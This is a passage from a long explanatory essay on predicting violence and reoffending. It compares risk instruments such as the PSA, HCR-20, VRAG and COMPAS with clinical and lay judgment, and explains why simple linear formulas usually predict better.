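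The PSA separately predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested for any new offence, or be arrested for a new violent one, using a different combination of the factors for each. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts that use the PSA, software converts the points for the first two predictions into scores on scales from 1 to 6. For violence, the judge sees only a yes-or-no flag for an elevated likelihood of arrest, without a percentage.

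Court staff can find all nine facts in databases, so nobody has to interview the defendant. This saves time, apparently without making the predictions less accurate. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes the researchers' finding that adding facts from interviews did not improve any of the three predictions. They tested only interview answers that a researcher can code and compare across thousands of cases, so an interview could still reveal something rare and important about one defendant.

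### The HCR-20 and structured professional judgment

The VRAG, the MacArthur tree and the PSA each produce a result that the assessor can change only by overriding it. With the HCR-20, the assessor draws the final conclusion. Silva (2020), in *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, calls it the most widely used violence risk tool in the world. The tool was first published in 1995 as a memory aid, and its third version came out in 2013.

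The HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical and Risk Management) has 20 items. In the second version, ten are about the person's past, such as previous violence, employment problems and substance use. Five are about their present state, such as impulsivity and lack of insight, and five are about the future, such as stress and a lack of personal support.

The assessor gathers information and rates how far each item is present. According to Gunenc et al. (2025), the third version then requires the assessor to rate how relevant each factor is to this person's violence, explain how the factors fit together (the formulation), imagine what future violence might look like, and plan how to prevent it. The assessor finishes with a summary judgment of how severe and how imminent the violence might be.

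For the prisoner, an assessor would mark previous violence as present and might decide that alcohol is much more relevant than his patchy work record. Her formulation might be that he attacks men who he thinks have humiliated him, usually when he is drunk. Her most worrying scenario might be that he meets the new partner in a bar within weeks of his release. Her plan could include a ban on contacting the couple, treatment for his drinking, and the job with his uncle if it is in another town. She might then rate him as high risk without the plan and moderate risk with it.

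A VRAG score provides none of this, but a psychiatrist who has to discharge a patient needs to know what to do next as well as how worried to be. This is probably why the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Assessing risk* guidance prefers structured professional judgment to both actuarial and unstructured methods.

Researchers have mostly tested the checklist within the HCR-20, though, rather than the whole method. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of 206 papers, found that 92% of the 191 studies of the second version relied on adding up the item scores, which turns the HCR-20 into a mechanical scale. Of the 21 studies of the third version, 18 examined the ratings of which factors were present, and none examined the scenarios or the management plans. Whether the assessor's final judgment is more accurate than the checklist's total is a separate question.

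Silva, who works at a high-security hospital in England, thinks the HCR-20 has taken over his profession. The National Health Service requires an updated HCR-20 every six months for patients in secure hospitals, including those with no history of violence. Silva writes that his psychologist colleagues spend dozens of hours on reports too long to read, and that they often update them after the clinical decision has been made. He also points out that only one randomised trial has tested whether a structured judgment tool reduces violence. The trial used a different tool, START, and found no benefit. One trial isn't conclusive, but so far there is almost no evidence that structured judgment helps prevent violence, which is the main argument for using it.

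### How accurate the instruments are

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. The studies covered 36 instruments and 10,460 people in 12 countries. To estimate accuracy, the reviewers pooled only studies that had at least 100 patients and were independent of the tool's developers.

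*A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) does the same kind of analysis for the revised VRAG, covering 15 studies with 3,932 participants. The VRAG's developers released the revision in 2013. It replaces the full Psychopathy Checklist score with one part of the checklist and adds an item on sexual offending.

| Instrument | Studies pooled | AUC for violent reoffending | 95% confidence interval |
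|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20, ten historical items only | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 |
| HCR-20 version 2, all items | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.72 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| Static-99 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| Revised VRAG | 7 | 0.72 | 0.69 to 0.75 |

The first four rows come from Ogonah and colleagues and the last from Au and colleagues. The Static-99 is a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, so its lower figure for violence in general is expected. The confidence intervals overlap, and these results give little reason to choose one of the other instruments over the rest. An instrument with an AUC of about 0.7 ranks the nonviolent patient as the higher risk in about three in ten pairs of one violent and one nonviolent patient.

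The instruments may do worse in settings unlike those they were developed in. Au and colleagues report that two studies tested whether the revised VRAG could predict violence by patients still in hospital, and neither found that it could. The 15 studies came from seven countries, not including the United States.

Almost all of this research has serious weaknesses. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of their 50 studies at high risk of bias, and Au and colleagues gave the same rating to all 15 of theirs. A major reason was that the studies seldom checked calibration, which only one of the 50 reported.

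If staff respond to a high score by supervising the patient more closely, they may prevent the violence, and a study of the instrument will then count a useful warning as a false positive. Ogonah and colleagues think this bias probably lowers the instruments' measured accuracy wherever staff actively manage the risk.

Another bias favours the instruments, because their designers often test them and may earn fees from manuals and training. Researchers pooled 104 samples from 83 studies of nine common tools and compared designers' studies with independent ones. They divided the odds of a moderate or high rating among people who went on to offend by the same odds among people who did not. This ratio was 6.2 in studies with a designer among the authors and 3.1 in the others. Designers may have trained their assessors better, or left disappointing results unpublished. The comparison is uncertain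 because only 12 of the samples came from designers' studies, and the difference was no longer clear when the researchers grouped moderate ratings with low ones. None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest.

The VRAG replications show a similar pattern. Harris, one of the tool's developers, was the lead author of two of the nine that Rossegger and colleagues list. In those two, 42% and 39% of the men in the prisoner's band reoffended, close to the published 35%. In the other seven, between 6% and 33% did. The studies also differed in country, length of follow-up and definition of reoffending, so authorship may not explain the difference.

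### Why added complexity has gained little

The ten historical items of the HCR-20 predicted violence about as well as all 20. In the MacArthur study, Monahan and colleagues dropped 28 of their original 134 risk factors because clinicians would find them hard to collect. The AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, even though one of the dropped factors was a psychopathy score that had separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than any other.

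In *A Coffee Can, factor analysis, and prediction of antisocial behavior*, Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005) made new scales by randomly drawing items from four established tools, including the VRAG and the Psychopathy Checklist. According to Silva's summary, the random scales were as useful as the established tools.

The most likely explanation is that the items overlap. A boy who is expelled from school is more likely than his classmates to be arrested young, drink heavily and later break the terms of his probation. Each of these facts is partly a sign of the same long-standing pattern of behaviour, so once an instrument contains a handful of them, another adds little. This doesn't mean that any facts would do, because the designers of earlier tools had already chosen every item that Kroner and colleagues could draw.

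Complex methods are also limited by the small number of violent people in their samples. A program that searches through enough facts will find some that went along with violence in its sample only by chance. Its predictions will then rely partly on these coincidences and be less accurate for new people, a problem statisticians call overfitting. A common guideline is to have at least 10 people with the outcome for each factor considered in an ordinary regression model, and at least 20 for more flexible methods. The MacArthur team had 176 violent patients and 106 factors, or fewer than two violent patients per factor. This may be why the later ten-tree version did so much worse on new patients.

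Machine learning can find much more complex patterns than a points scale or a single decision tree, which makes the shortage worse. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies that reported 40 models, mostly of criminal violence. The review included only "black box" methods, whose workings a person cannot easily follow, such as neural networks and random forests (which combine many decision trees). The reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

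An AUC of 0.99 would be close to perfect, and far above anything in independent tests of the older instruments. But only three of the 38 studies tested their model on data from a different place or period, and one of those three found that its model did not generalise well. Half of the models had fewer than 10 violent people per factor. In six studies, the definition of the outcome may have included information used to make the prediction, which would make prediction artificially easy. Kozhevnikova and colleagues judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias and three at low risk.

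More data could solve overfitting, and some newer studies draw on hundreds of thousands of people. But it wouldn't help with causes of violence that arise later. Whether the prisoner attacks anyone may depend on whether he starts drinking again or meets someone who provokes him, and neither fact is in his file. A fair test would compare how well a complex model and a short checklist predict violence in the same new group of people. Until the complex model has done better in several such tests, a high AUC on the data used to build it is a poor reason to prefer it.

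## Direct comparisons of human judgment and formulas

The common instruments have an AUC of about 0.7 in independent studies, while the emergency-department clinicians in Lidz and colleagues' study had an AUC of about 0.59. The gap suggests that formulas predict better, but the two figures come from studies with different people, follow-up periods and definitions of violence. A fairer test gives the clinician and the formula the same cases and checks both against the same outcomes.

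### From 20 studies to 136

Meehl collected about 20 such tests for his 1954 book. According to Viljoen and colleagues, he found that the formula was about as accurate as the clinician, or more accurate, in all but one. This count treats a tie as a success for the formula. That makes sense for a prison service choosing between the two, since a clerk can apply the formula in ten minutes while a psychologist's assessment takes an afternoon, but a tie is not evidence that the formula predicts better.

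By 1996, Grove and Meehl had collected 136 comparisons of formulas and clinicians. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them and the clinician in eight, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which pooled the results statistically. They found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) searched 56 years of research and found 67 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. In the set that met their strictest standards, formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians. If clinicians were right half the time, formulas would make six or seven more correct predictions in every 100.

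Both meta-analyses covered much more than crime, from vocational assessment to attempts to diagnose homosexuality, and neither included more than ten studies of offending. In the 2006 meta-analysis, formulas predicted offending better than human judgment by 0.17 standard deviations, a small difference by the usual conventions, and only four studies contributed to that figure. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) quotes Ægisdóttir's team as calling formulas "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime. Viljoen and colleagues quote the same article as saying that the overall evidence for formulas is "not overwhelming". Both quotations are fair, but the second is the safer summary because the difference was small and the studies were few.

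The ten studies of offending in Grove's meta-analysis were also a poor test of clinicians. Only one, a 1952 study of 100 children, had assessors rate the risk of offending. In four others, researchers treated a legal decision, such as releasing someone or recommending jail, as the prediction. The other five used substitutes such as a general prognosis, or how someone had sorted people by their answers to a personality or inkblot test.

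Clinicians' disadvantage relative to formulas varied with the information they had. Grove's team found that it was largest when clinicians had only an interview, and Ægisdóttir's team found that it was smaller when clinicians knew the base rate.

### Clinicians and a formula on the same patients

Gardner, Lidz and their co-workers ran one of the more direct early tests. Clinicians in a psychiatric emergency room used a five-point scale to rate how concerned they were that each patient would be violent. The researchers followed 784 patients for six months and then built a formula from six items, including past violence.

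The formula produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the formula must have distinguished violent from nonviolent patients more accurately.

The formula had an advantage, because Gardner and colleagues estimated its accuracy after they knew who had been violent. They corrected statistically for the risk that it had picked up coincidences in this sample, but a correction is weaker evidence than a test on new patients. The clinicians may also have prevented some violence by admitting a patient or arranging treatment. That would probably lower their measured accuracy more than the formula's, since the patients who worried them were not always the ones with high scores on the formula.

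### What nine reviews had and had not compared

By the end of the 1990s, many researchers thought it was settled that formulas outperformed clinical judgment. Quinsey and his fellow developers of the VRAG argued in 1998 that actuarial methods should replace clinical judgment completely. By 2010, researchers had produced more than 400 risk tools, while research on unaided judgment had almost stopped. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objected in 2014 that there was "no persuasive evidence" that the tools predicted reoffending better than judges did. She pointed out that most of the comparisons came from other fields, such as medical diagnosis and business failure.

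Viljoen and colleagues' 2021 article was an umbrella review, or a review of reviews. They searched 15 databases and found nine reviews that compared structured with unaided predictions of offending. None had this comparison as its main purpose. Mossman, for example, mainly wanted to demonstrate the use of AUCs, and a team led by James Bonta was looking for risk factors among offenders with mental disorders. Only two of the meta-analyses, by Laura Guy and by Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, covered tools that professionals use in practice. The others covered formulas that researchers made for their studies.

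Four of the meta-analyses reported results that Viljoen and colleagues could express as AUCs. The number of studies or samples behind each figure is in brackets.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Unaided judgment | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossman (1994) | Violence | 0.67 (17) | 0.71 (14) |
| Bonta and colleagues (1998) | Violence by offenders with mental disorders | 0.55 (3) | 0.65 (8) |
| Guy (2008) | Any offending | 0.58 (6) | 0.67 (45) |
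| Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2009) | Violence by people who had committed sexual offences | 0.56 (7) | 0.71 (15) |

The formulas scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher, which means they ranked about 4 to 15 more pairs correctly in every 100. But each of these reviews averaged largely different studies for the clinicians and the formulas, so part of the gap could come from differences in the people studied and how long they were followed.

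Mossman's figure of 0.71 is for formulas that researchers had tested on people other than those used to build them. For formulas without such a test, his average was 0.89. Comparing that 0.89 with the clinicians' 0.67 would make formulas seem far better than they were.

The reviews differed on structured professional judgment. Guy's average for it was 0.68, about the same as for actuarial tools. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found an average of 0.63 for predicting sexual offences, compared with 0.62 for unaided judgment, though the 0.63 came from only six studies.

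### Why the older evidence favours formulas

Viljoen and colleagues also examined the 46 studies of unaided judgment included in these reviews. The studies covered 11,174 people. Twelve compared clinicians with a risk tool on the same people, and nine compared them with a formula made for research. The other 25 tested clinicians without comparing them with any formula.

Litwack's complaint about treating decisions as predictions applies to much of this work. Only 15 of the 46 studies recorded an explicit rating of risk. In 19, the researchers inferred the prediction from a legal decision, and in 12 they used some other substitute. Of the 12 studies that directly compared judgment with a risk tool, only six had an explicit rating. In one of the other six, researchers observed parole board meetings about 162 sex offenders and inferred the members' views of risk from what they said.

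A legal decision is a bad substitute for a judge's prediction of dangerousness because judges weigh more than risk. They may jail a man because his crime was serious, even if they think he is harmless, or release a man because the jail is full, even if he worries them.

In 38 of the studies, professionals judged risk as part of their ordinary work and could then try to prevent the violence they feared. In every study with a tool or formula, researchers scored it only for research, so nobody acted on the score. Researchers may also have scored the tools more carefully than a busy probation officer would.

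The formulas made for research had another advantage. Viljoen and colleagues found that researchers had not tested nine of ten such formulas on new people, and Mossman's figures suggest that skipping this test can raise an AUC a great deal.

These problems mostly bias the comparison in the formula's favor, so its true lead is probably smaller than the older AUCs imply. Viljoen and colleagues still expected tools to prove more accurate. But they assessed the evidence with GRADE, a framework medical researchers use to rate how much to trust a body of studies, and concluded that the evidence was not good enough to support the claim.

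### The 2025 meta-analysis

The same group then did the comparison they had called for. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only studies that had tested both methods directly against each other. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the preferred answer. They found 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments, from which they took 169 effect sizes. (An effect size here is a measure of how well one method predicted one outcome. A study could supply several, and the statistical model allowed for the fact that results from the same study tend to resemble each other.)

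Tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending in general significantly better than unaided judgment did. The result held when the researchers accounted for the studies' risk of bias, and it did not depend on the population, the assessment setting or how a study measured offending.

This is much stronger evidence than the older reviews provided, because differences between groups of studies can no longer explain the gap. With so many judgments, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the finding shows that tools predict better, but not necessarily much better. Because it concerns the tools' total scores, it also doesn't show that a clinician who fills in a tool and then departs from the total will do better than one who never used it.

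### COMPAS and the online volunteers

While specialists were arguing about clinicians, a study of people with no training attracted far more attention. It compared their predictions with those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that more than a million offenders had been assessed with COMPAS since 1998.

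COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions that staff ask defendants after arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10, with separate models for violent and general reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The company that owns the tool treats it as proprietary.

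Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with 400 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each one, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and immediately learned whether the prediction was right.

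The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Neither did very much better than predicting no new arrest for every defendant, which would have been right about 52% of the time because 48% had a new arrest within two years.

Dressel and Farid also built a formula that predicted almost as well as COMPAS using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions. This result is weaker evidence against formulas than their first. It suggests that most of the 137 questions add little to the prediction, which fits the earlier evidence that short lists of facts do as well as long ones. Comparing 2 facts with 137 also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the overall risk score uses relatively few of the answers.

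That last point comes from *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and six colleagues. Several of the eight had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment. They noted that COMPAS's three-point lead was statistically significant, so strictly speaking the volunteers had done worse. They also argued that the experiment gave the volunteers unusual help. The descriptions contained almost nothing but good predictors of crime, whereas a judge has to find these among victim statements, lawyers' arguments and family details. Dressel and Farid had also, in effect, trained the volunteers by telling them the right answer after each case.

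Some of Holsinger and colleagues' other objections are weaker. Participants earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right, and the critics suggested that the bonus might have led some participants to look up what predicts crime on the internet or in an old textbook. They also thought the advertised title, "Predicting Crime", might have attracted people with a background in criminal justice. Both are possible, but the critics offered no evidence that either happened often enough to matter.

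### Testing the tie under other conditions

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied how common reoffending was, whether participants learned the right answers, and how much information they had. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people on Mechanical Turk, using four sets of cases.

| Cases | Outcome | Number of cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Broward County | Any new arrest | 1,000 | 48% |
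| The same defendants | New arrest for a violent crime | 1,000 | 11% |
| People under supervision in a midwestern state | Any new arrest | 311 | 29% |
| People on probation in a southwestern state | Return to jail or prison | 1,954 | 9% |

Courts had scored the Broward defendants with COMPAS. The other two groups had been scored with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers ten areas such as criminal history, work and substance use. Those details allowed Lin and colleagues to write two versions of each case. The short version gave the person's age, sex and number of past arrests. The rich version gave age, sex and a sentence on each of the ten areas, for instance that the person had a serious drinking problem that interfered with work.

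Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale instead of answering yes or no. Their bonus depended on a score of 1 − (*Y* − *p*)² for each case, where *p* was the probability they gave and *Y* was 1 if the person reoffended and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, someone who thinks the risk is 20% will earn the most on average by saying 20%. The researchers repeatedly told everyone the base rate. They randomly assigned participants to receive feedback after each case or no feedback and, for the LSI-R cases, to see short or rich descriptions.

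For comparison, the researchers also fitted their own formulas to the facts that the participants saw. They tested each formula only on cases they had not used to fit it, so overfitting could not inflate the results.

The next table gives the share of correct predictions for the Broward defendants, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". For participants who received feedback, it uses only their last ten answers, after they had had a chance to learn.

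| Outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 64% | 62% | 65% | 68% |
| New arrest for a violent crime | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row reproduces Dressel and Farid's result. In the second row, and in both groups of LSI-R cases, participants did worse than the existing tool and the researchers' formula, especially without feedback.

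### Why laypeople tied in one setting and lost in the others

The main difference between the two rows is the base rate. Lin and colleagues found that participants consistently overestimated the risk when reoffending was uncommon. Predicting reoffending too often does limited harm if about half of the defendants reoffend, since many of those predictions will be right anyway, but most will be wrong if only 11% reoffend.

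The 60% accuracy of participants without feedback shows how strong this tendency was. They made about 400 mistakes in every 1,000 predictions. Because the base rate was 11%, at most about 110 of those mistakes could have been violent people judged safe. At least 290 must have been false alarms, even though the participants knew the base rate.

Feedback corrected much of this, because people who saw case after case end without a violent arrest became less likely to predict one. But feedback was not the main reason for Dressel and Farid's near tie, although Holsinger and colleagues had suspected it might be. Without feedback, participants in the same setting were only two percentage points less accurate.

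However, accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is this rare. A rule that always predicted no violent arrest would have matched COMPAS's 89% accuracy, so comparing rankings is more useful.

When the descriptions were short, participants ranked people about as well as a formula that used the same facts. Age and the number of past arrests carry most of the useful information in a short description, so there is little for a person to get wrong. When the descriptions were more detailed, the formula's ranking improved, but the participants' ranking barely changed.

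Lin and colleagues illustrate the result with an agency that can supervise only half of its cases and tries to choose the riskier ones. Choosing at random would cover 50% of the people who go on to reoffend. Among the southwestern probationers, choosing by participants' ratings of the rich descriptions would have covered 58%, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' formula. For the midwestern group, the figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. The LSI-R's lead over the participants was therefore 16 percentage points in the southwestern group and five in the midwestern group.

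The extra facts did not mislead participants but helped them little. Feedback may not solve this problem, because learning that most people do not reoffend helps someone lower all their estimates without showing them who should get the higher ones. The experiment cannot settle this. Participants who received feedback kept changing how they used the scale, so Lin and colleagues left them out of the ranking analysis. The researchers did think that improving judges' rankings could be harder than correcting their tendency to overpredict.

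These results also bear on whether American courts should admit expert testimony based on risk instruments, since courts can exclude testimony that merely repeats what jurors could work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that the instruments add nothing to a lay person's judgment. It replies that people naturally but wrongly expect someone who was recently violent to be violent again, and that an instrument can correct this error. Lin and colleagues' findings support that reply, at least for outcomes as uncommon as a violent arrest.

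### What the experiments leave untested

Laypeople reading descriptions are a poor stand-in for a clinician who has met the person. But the experiments also made the task too easy in one respect, because someone had already selected the relevant facts, which is a large part of what a structured tool does. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even their rich descriptions contained only facts that help predict reoffending, and they call for studies that include irrelevant or distracting material. People who have to pick out the useful facts from a thick file might do worse than their participants did.

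In another respect, the experiments were too hard. The prisoner who broke a stranger's jaw would appear in a short description as a 23-year-old man with one earlier arrest. The rich version would add something about his work and drinking, but neither would include his threat or his flush of anger. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's terms, the participants had no *U*, the information that a human assessor can see but that is missing from the data. The experiments therefore could not have detected any improvement in predictions from facts revealed in interviews. They also removed many things that might mislead an interviewer, such as a prisoner's charm.

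The experiments also do not test expertise. A forensic psychologist may know that most released offenders are not rearrested for violence within two years, and so avoid the participants' worst mistake, but she may also have picked up false beliefs about what makes people dangerous. Lin and colleagues mention several studies in which tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did, so professional experience evidently does not always make people as accurate as the tools.

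Comparisons between people and tools also depend on how the AUC for human judgment is calculated. Dressel and Farid's 400 participants made 20,000 predictions about 1,000 defendants, about 20 for each. To calculate an AUC, they ranked the defendants by the share of participants who had predicted a new crime. This measures the judgment of a crowd, which is often better than that of its average member. Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each participant and averaged the results. Their method is closer to what happens in court, where a defendant usually faces one judge or one psychologist. A parole board that averaged its members' independent estimates, however, might gain some of the crowd's advantage.

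The best evidence about clinicians who know the person comes from comparisons made in real practice, like those in the 2025 meta-analysis, and it favours the tools. Medicine is a partial exception. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with formulas for predicting how patients would fare. The clinicians were about as good as the formulas at distinguishing patients who had different outcomes, and sometimes better. The reviewers rated 39 of the studies at high risk of bias, so the finding is shaky, but it is a reason not to assume that formulas will beat experts in every field, particularly where the expert has examined the patient and may later learn what happened.

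## Why formulas usually predict better

Clinicians often have every fact that the formula uses and several more, yet they usually predict violence less accurately. They must lose accuracy when they turn the facts into a prediction. They may give one fact too much weight, or weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. They may also gain some accuracy from knowledge that the formula lacks. The lens model, a method that grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s, separates these effects.

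### Splitting accuracy into parts

Suppose a psychologist reads ten facts about each of 200 prisoners and rates how violent she expects each man to be after release. Researchers then follow the released men and score how violent each one was. They build two linear formulas, which multiply each fact by a fixed weight and add up the results. One uses the weights that best predict the men's violence, and the other uses the weights that best predict the psychologist's ratings.

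An equation that Tucker published in 1964 then breaks down the psychologist's accuracy:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 0 if two things have no linear relationship and 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step.

| Symbol | The correlation between |
|---|---|
| r_a | the psychologist's ratings and the men's actual violence |
| R_e | the best linear formula's predictions and the actual violence |
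| R_s | the psychologist's ratings and the linear formula fitted to them |
| G | the predictions of the two formulas |
| C | the parts of the violence and of the ratings that the two formulas leave unexplained |

R_e is the upper limit on how accurately any linear formula can predict from these ten facts. G is high if the psychologist weighs the facts roughly as the best such formula does. Researchers usually call R_s consistency, because a psychologist who always applied the same linear rule would score 1.

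A low R_s, however, could mean either that the psychologist is erratic or that she is responding to something real that the ten facts don't cover. C distinguishes the two. It is positive if the men she rates higher than her usual rule implies also turn out more violent than the best formula predicts. C therefore measures valid knowledge that no linear rule captures, and a real understanding of the prisoner would show up there.

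In an invented example, R_e is 0.45, R_s is 0.70, G is 0.80 and C is 0.05. The first term of the equation is 0.80 × 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.25. The second term is 0.05 × 0.89 × 0.71, or about 0.03. The psychologist's accuracy is therefore 0.28.

If the linear formula fitted to her ratings replaces the psychologist, R_s becomes 1, the second half of the equation becomes zero, and the equation reduces to G·R_e, which is 0.36. This formula only imitates her and uses no information about who became violent, but it predicts better than she does. The formula with the best weights reaches 0.45. Her poor weights lowered her accuracy by 0.09 and her inconsistency lowered it by another 0.11, while her special knowledge raised it by only 0.03. She would need a C of about 0.31 to match the best formula.

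The target depends on how good the formula is. An AUC of 0.7, typical of violence instruments, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 if half the people become violent, and less if violence is rarer. With an R_e of 0.35 and the same R_s and G, the psychologist would need a C of only 0.23. A clinician has the best chance of beating a formula when the formula is weak and a person could know in advance what it misses.

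### How much judges know beyond the formula

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Most were laboratory tasks with little connection to crime. On average, judges weighed the facts fairly well (G was 0.81) and were fairly consistent (R_s was 0.80). Their accuracy was 0.55, while linear models of the same judges would have reached 0.64.

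The average C was only 0.05, and the median was zero. The average partly reflects an assumption, because many of the laboratory papers had not reported C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered a zero for them. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data, but it makes the average weaker evidence that judges know almost nothing beyond a linear rule.

The figures for experts are more favourable to human judgment. In the 27 tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, and replacing an expert with a linear model would have gained only about 0.01. C was also higher when judges had to find or assess the facts themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). A psychologist interviewing a prisoner is more like the judges who had to find or assess the facts themselves.

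Experts therefore probably do know things that linear models of their judgments leave out. But if the psychologist in the example had a C of 0.17, her accuracy would rise only to 0.36, which matches the model of her ratings but is below the best formula's 0.45. An average over many kinds of expert tasks also can't show how much clinicians know about violence.

In *Predicting Violence in Newly Admitted Inmates*, Cooper and Werner (1990) applied the lens model to predictions of violence. They gave ten psychologists and 11 case managers 17 facts about each of 33 men entering a federal prison and asked them to predict who would be violent in the first six months. The staff's predictions were inaccurate, and they often disagreed with one another. The analysis suggested that the staff had weighted the facts wrongly, which lowers G. But with 17 facts and only 33 men, an equation can fit the outcomes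 well by coincidence, so the study is weak evidence of what the right weights were.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

In the best-known test of this idea, *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reused ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' diagnoses.

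The psychologists' judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' predictions averaged 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models still did better than their psychologists.

Goldberg attributed the gain to removing the effects of boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction. These can lead a psychologist to rate two identical profiles differently, while a model of her judgments always rates them the same. But the model also copies her consistent mistakes, such as giving too much weight to tattoos as a sign of danger.

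Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. The averaged ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model fitted to those averages correlated 0.33. Averaging cancels much of the random error, as a model does, but it also keeps any nonlinear knowledge that the psychologists share. However, few hospitals can have 29 psychologists read every file, and even the averaged ratings were much less accurate than the best linear formula, which correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses.

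According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a similar result for bail hearings when they trained a computer model to predict judges' decisions about whom to release. In simulations, following the model would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did. They measured crime mainly by missed court dates, so the result shows the harm of inconsistency more clearly in bail decisions than in predictions of violence.

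### Why rough weights are good enough

Goldberg's result seems to suggest that the models work because they extract a psychologist's wisdom and discard her errors. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tested this by comparing models of judges with formulas that contained almost no wisdom. He and Bernard Corrigan made 10,000 formulas for each of five data sets. They drew the weights at random, except that each fact had to count in the right direction, so that better test scores, for instance, always raised the prediction. They also tried putting all the facts on a common scale and giving them equal weight.

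| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
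| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of judges, and equal weights did better than both in every row. So the judges' particular weights added little, and most of the benefit came from applying any sensible rule consistently.

Different weights often produce similar rankings, so the choice of weights matters less than one might expect. Suppose one scoring sheet counts a prisoner's drinking twice and his violent record once, and another does the reverse. If drinking and record are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the two totals have a correlation of 0.80. Risk factors for violence tend to be positively correlated, which makes the totals more alike. If drinking and record have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.93.

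Equal weights can predict better than weights fitted to a small sample, because the fitted weights are unreliable. Dawes suggests having 15 to 20 people for each fact before trusting fitted weights more than equal ones. The grade predictions used ten facts about 90 students, or nine students per fact, and equal weights predicted better. The diagnosis task had 78 patients per fact, and fitted weights predicted clearly better.

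Some risk tools use a similar simplification. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the designers of the PSA, the nine-factor tool for pretrial decisions, apparently rounded its statistical weights to whole numbers.

Equal weights still require somebody to choose the facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thinks experts are valuable for this. Their whole task, he writes, quoting his work with Corrigan, is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". He describes a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded did.

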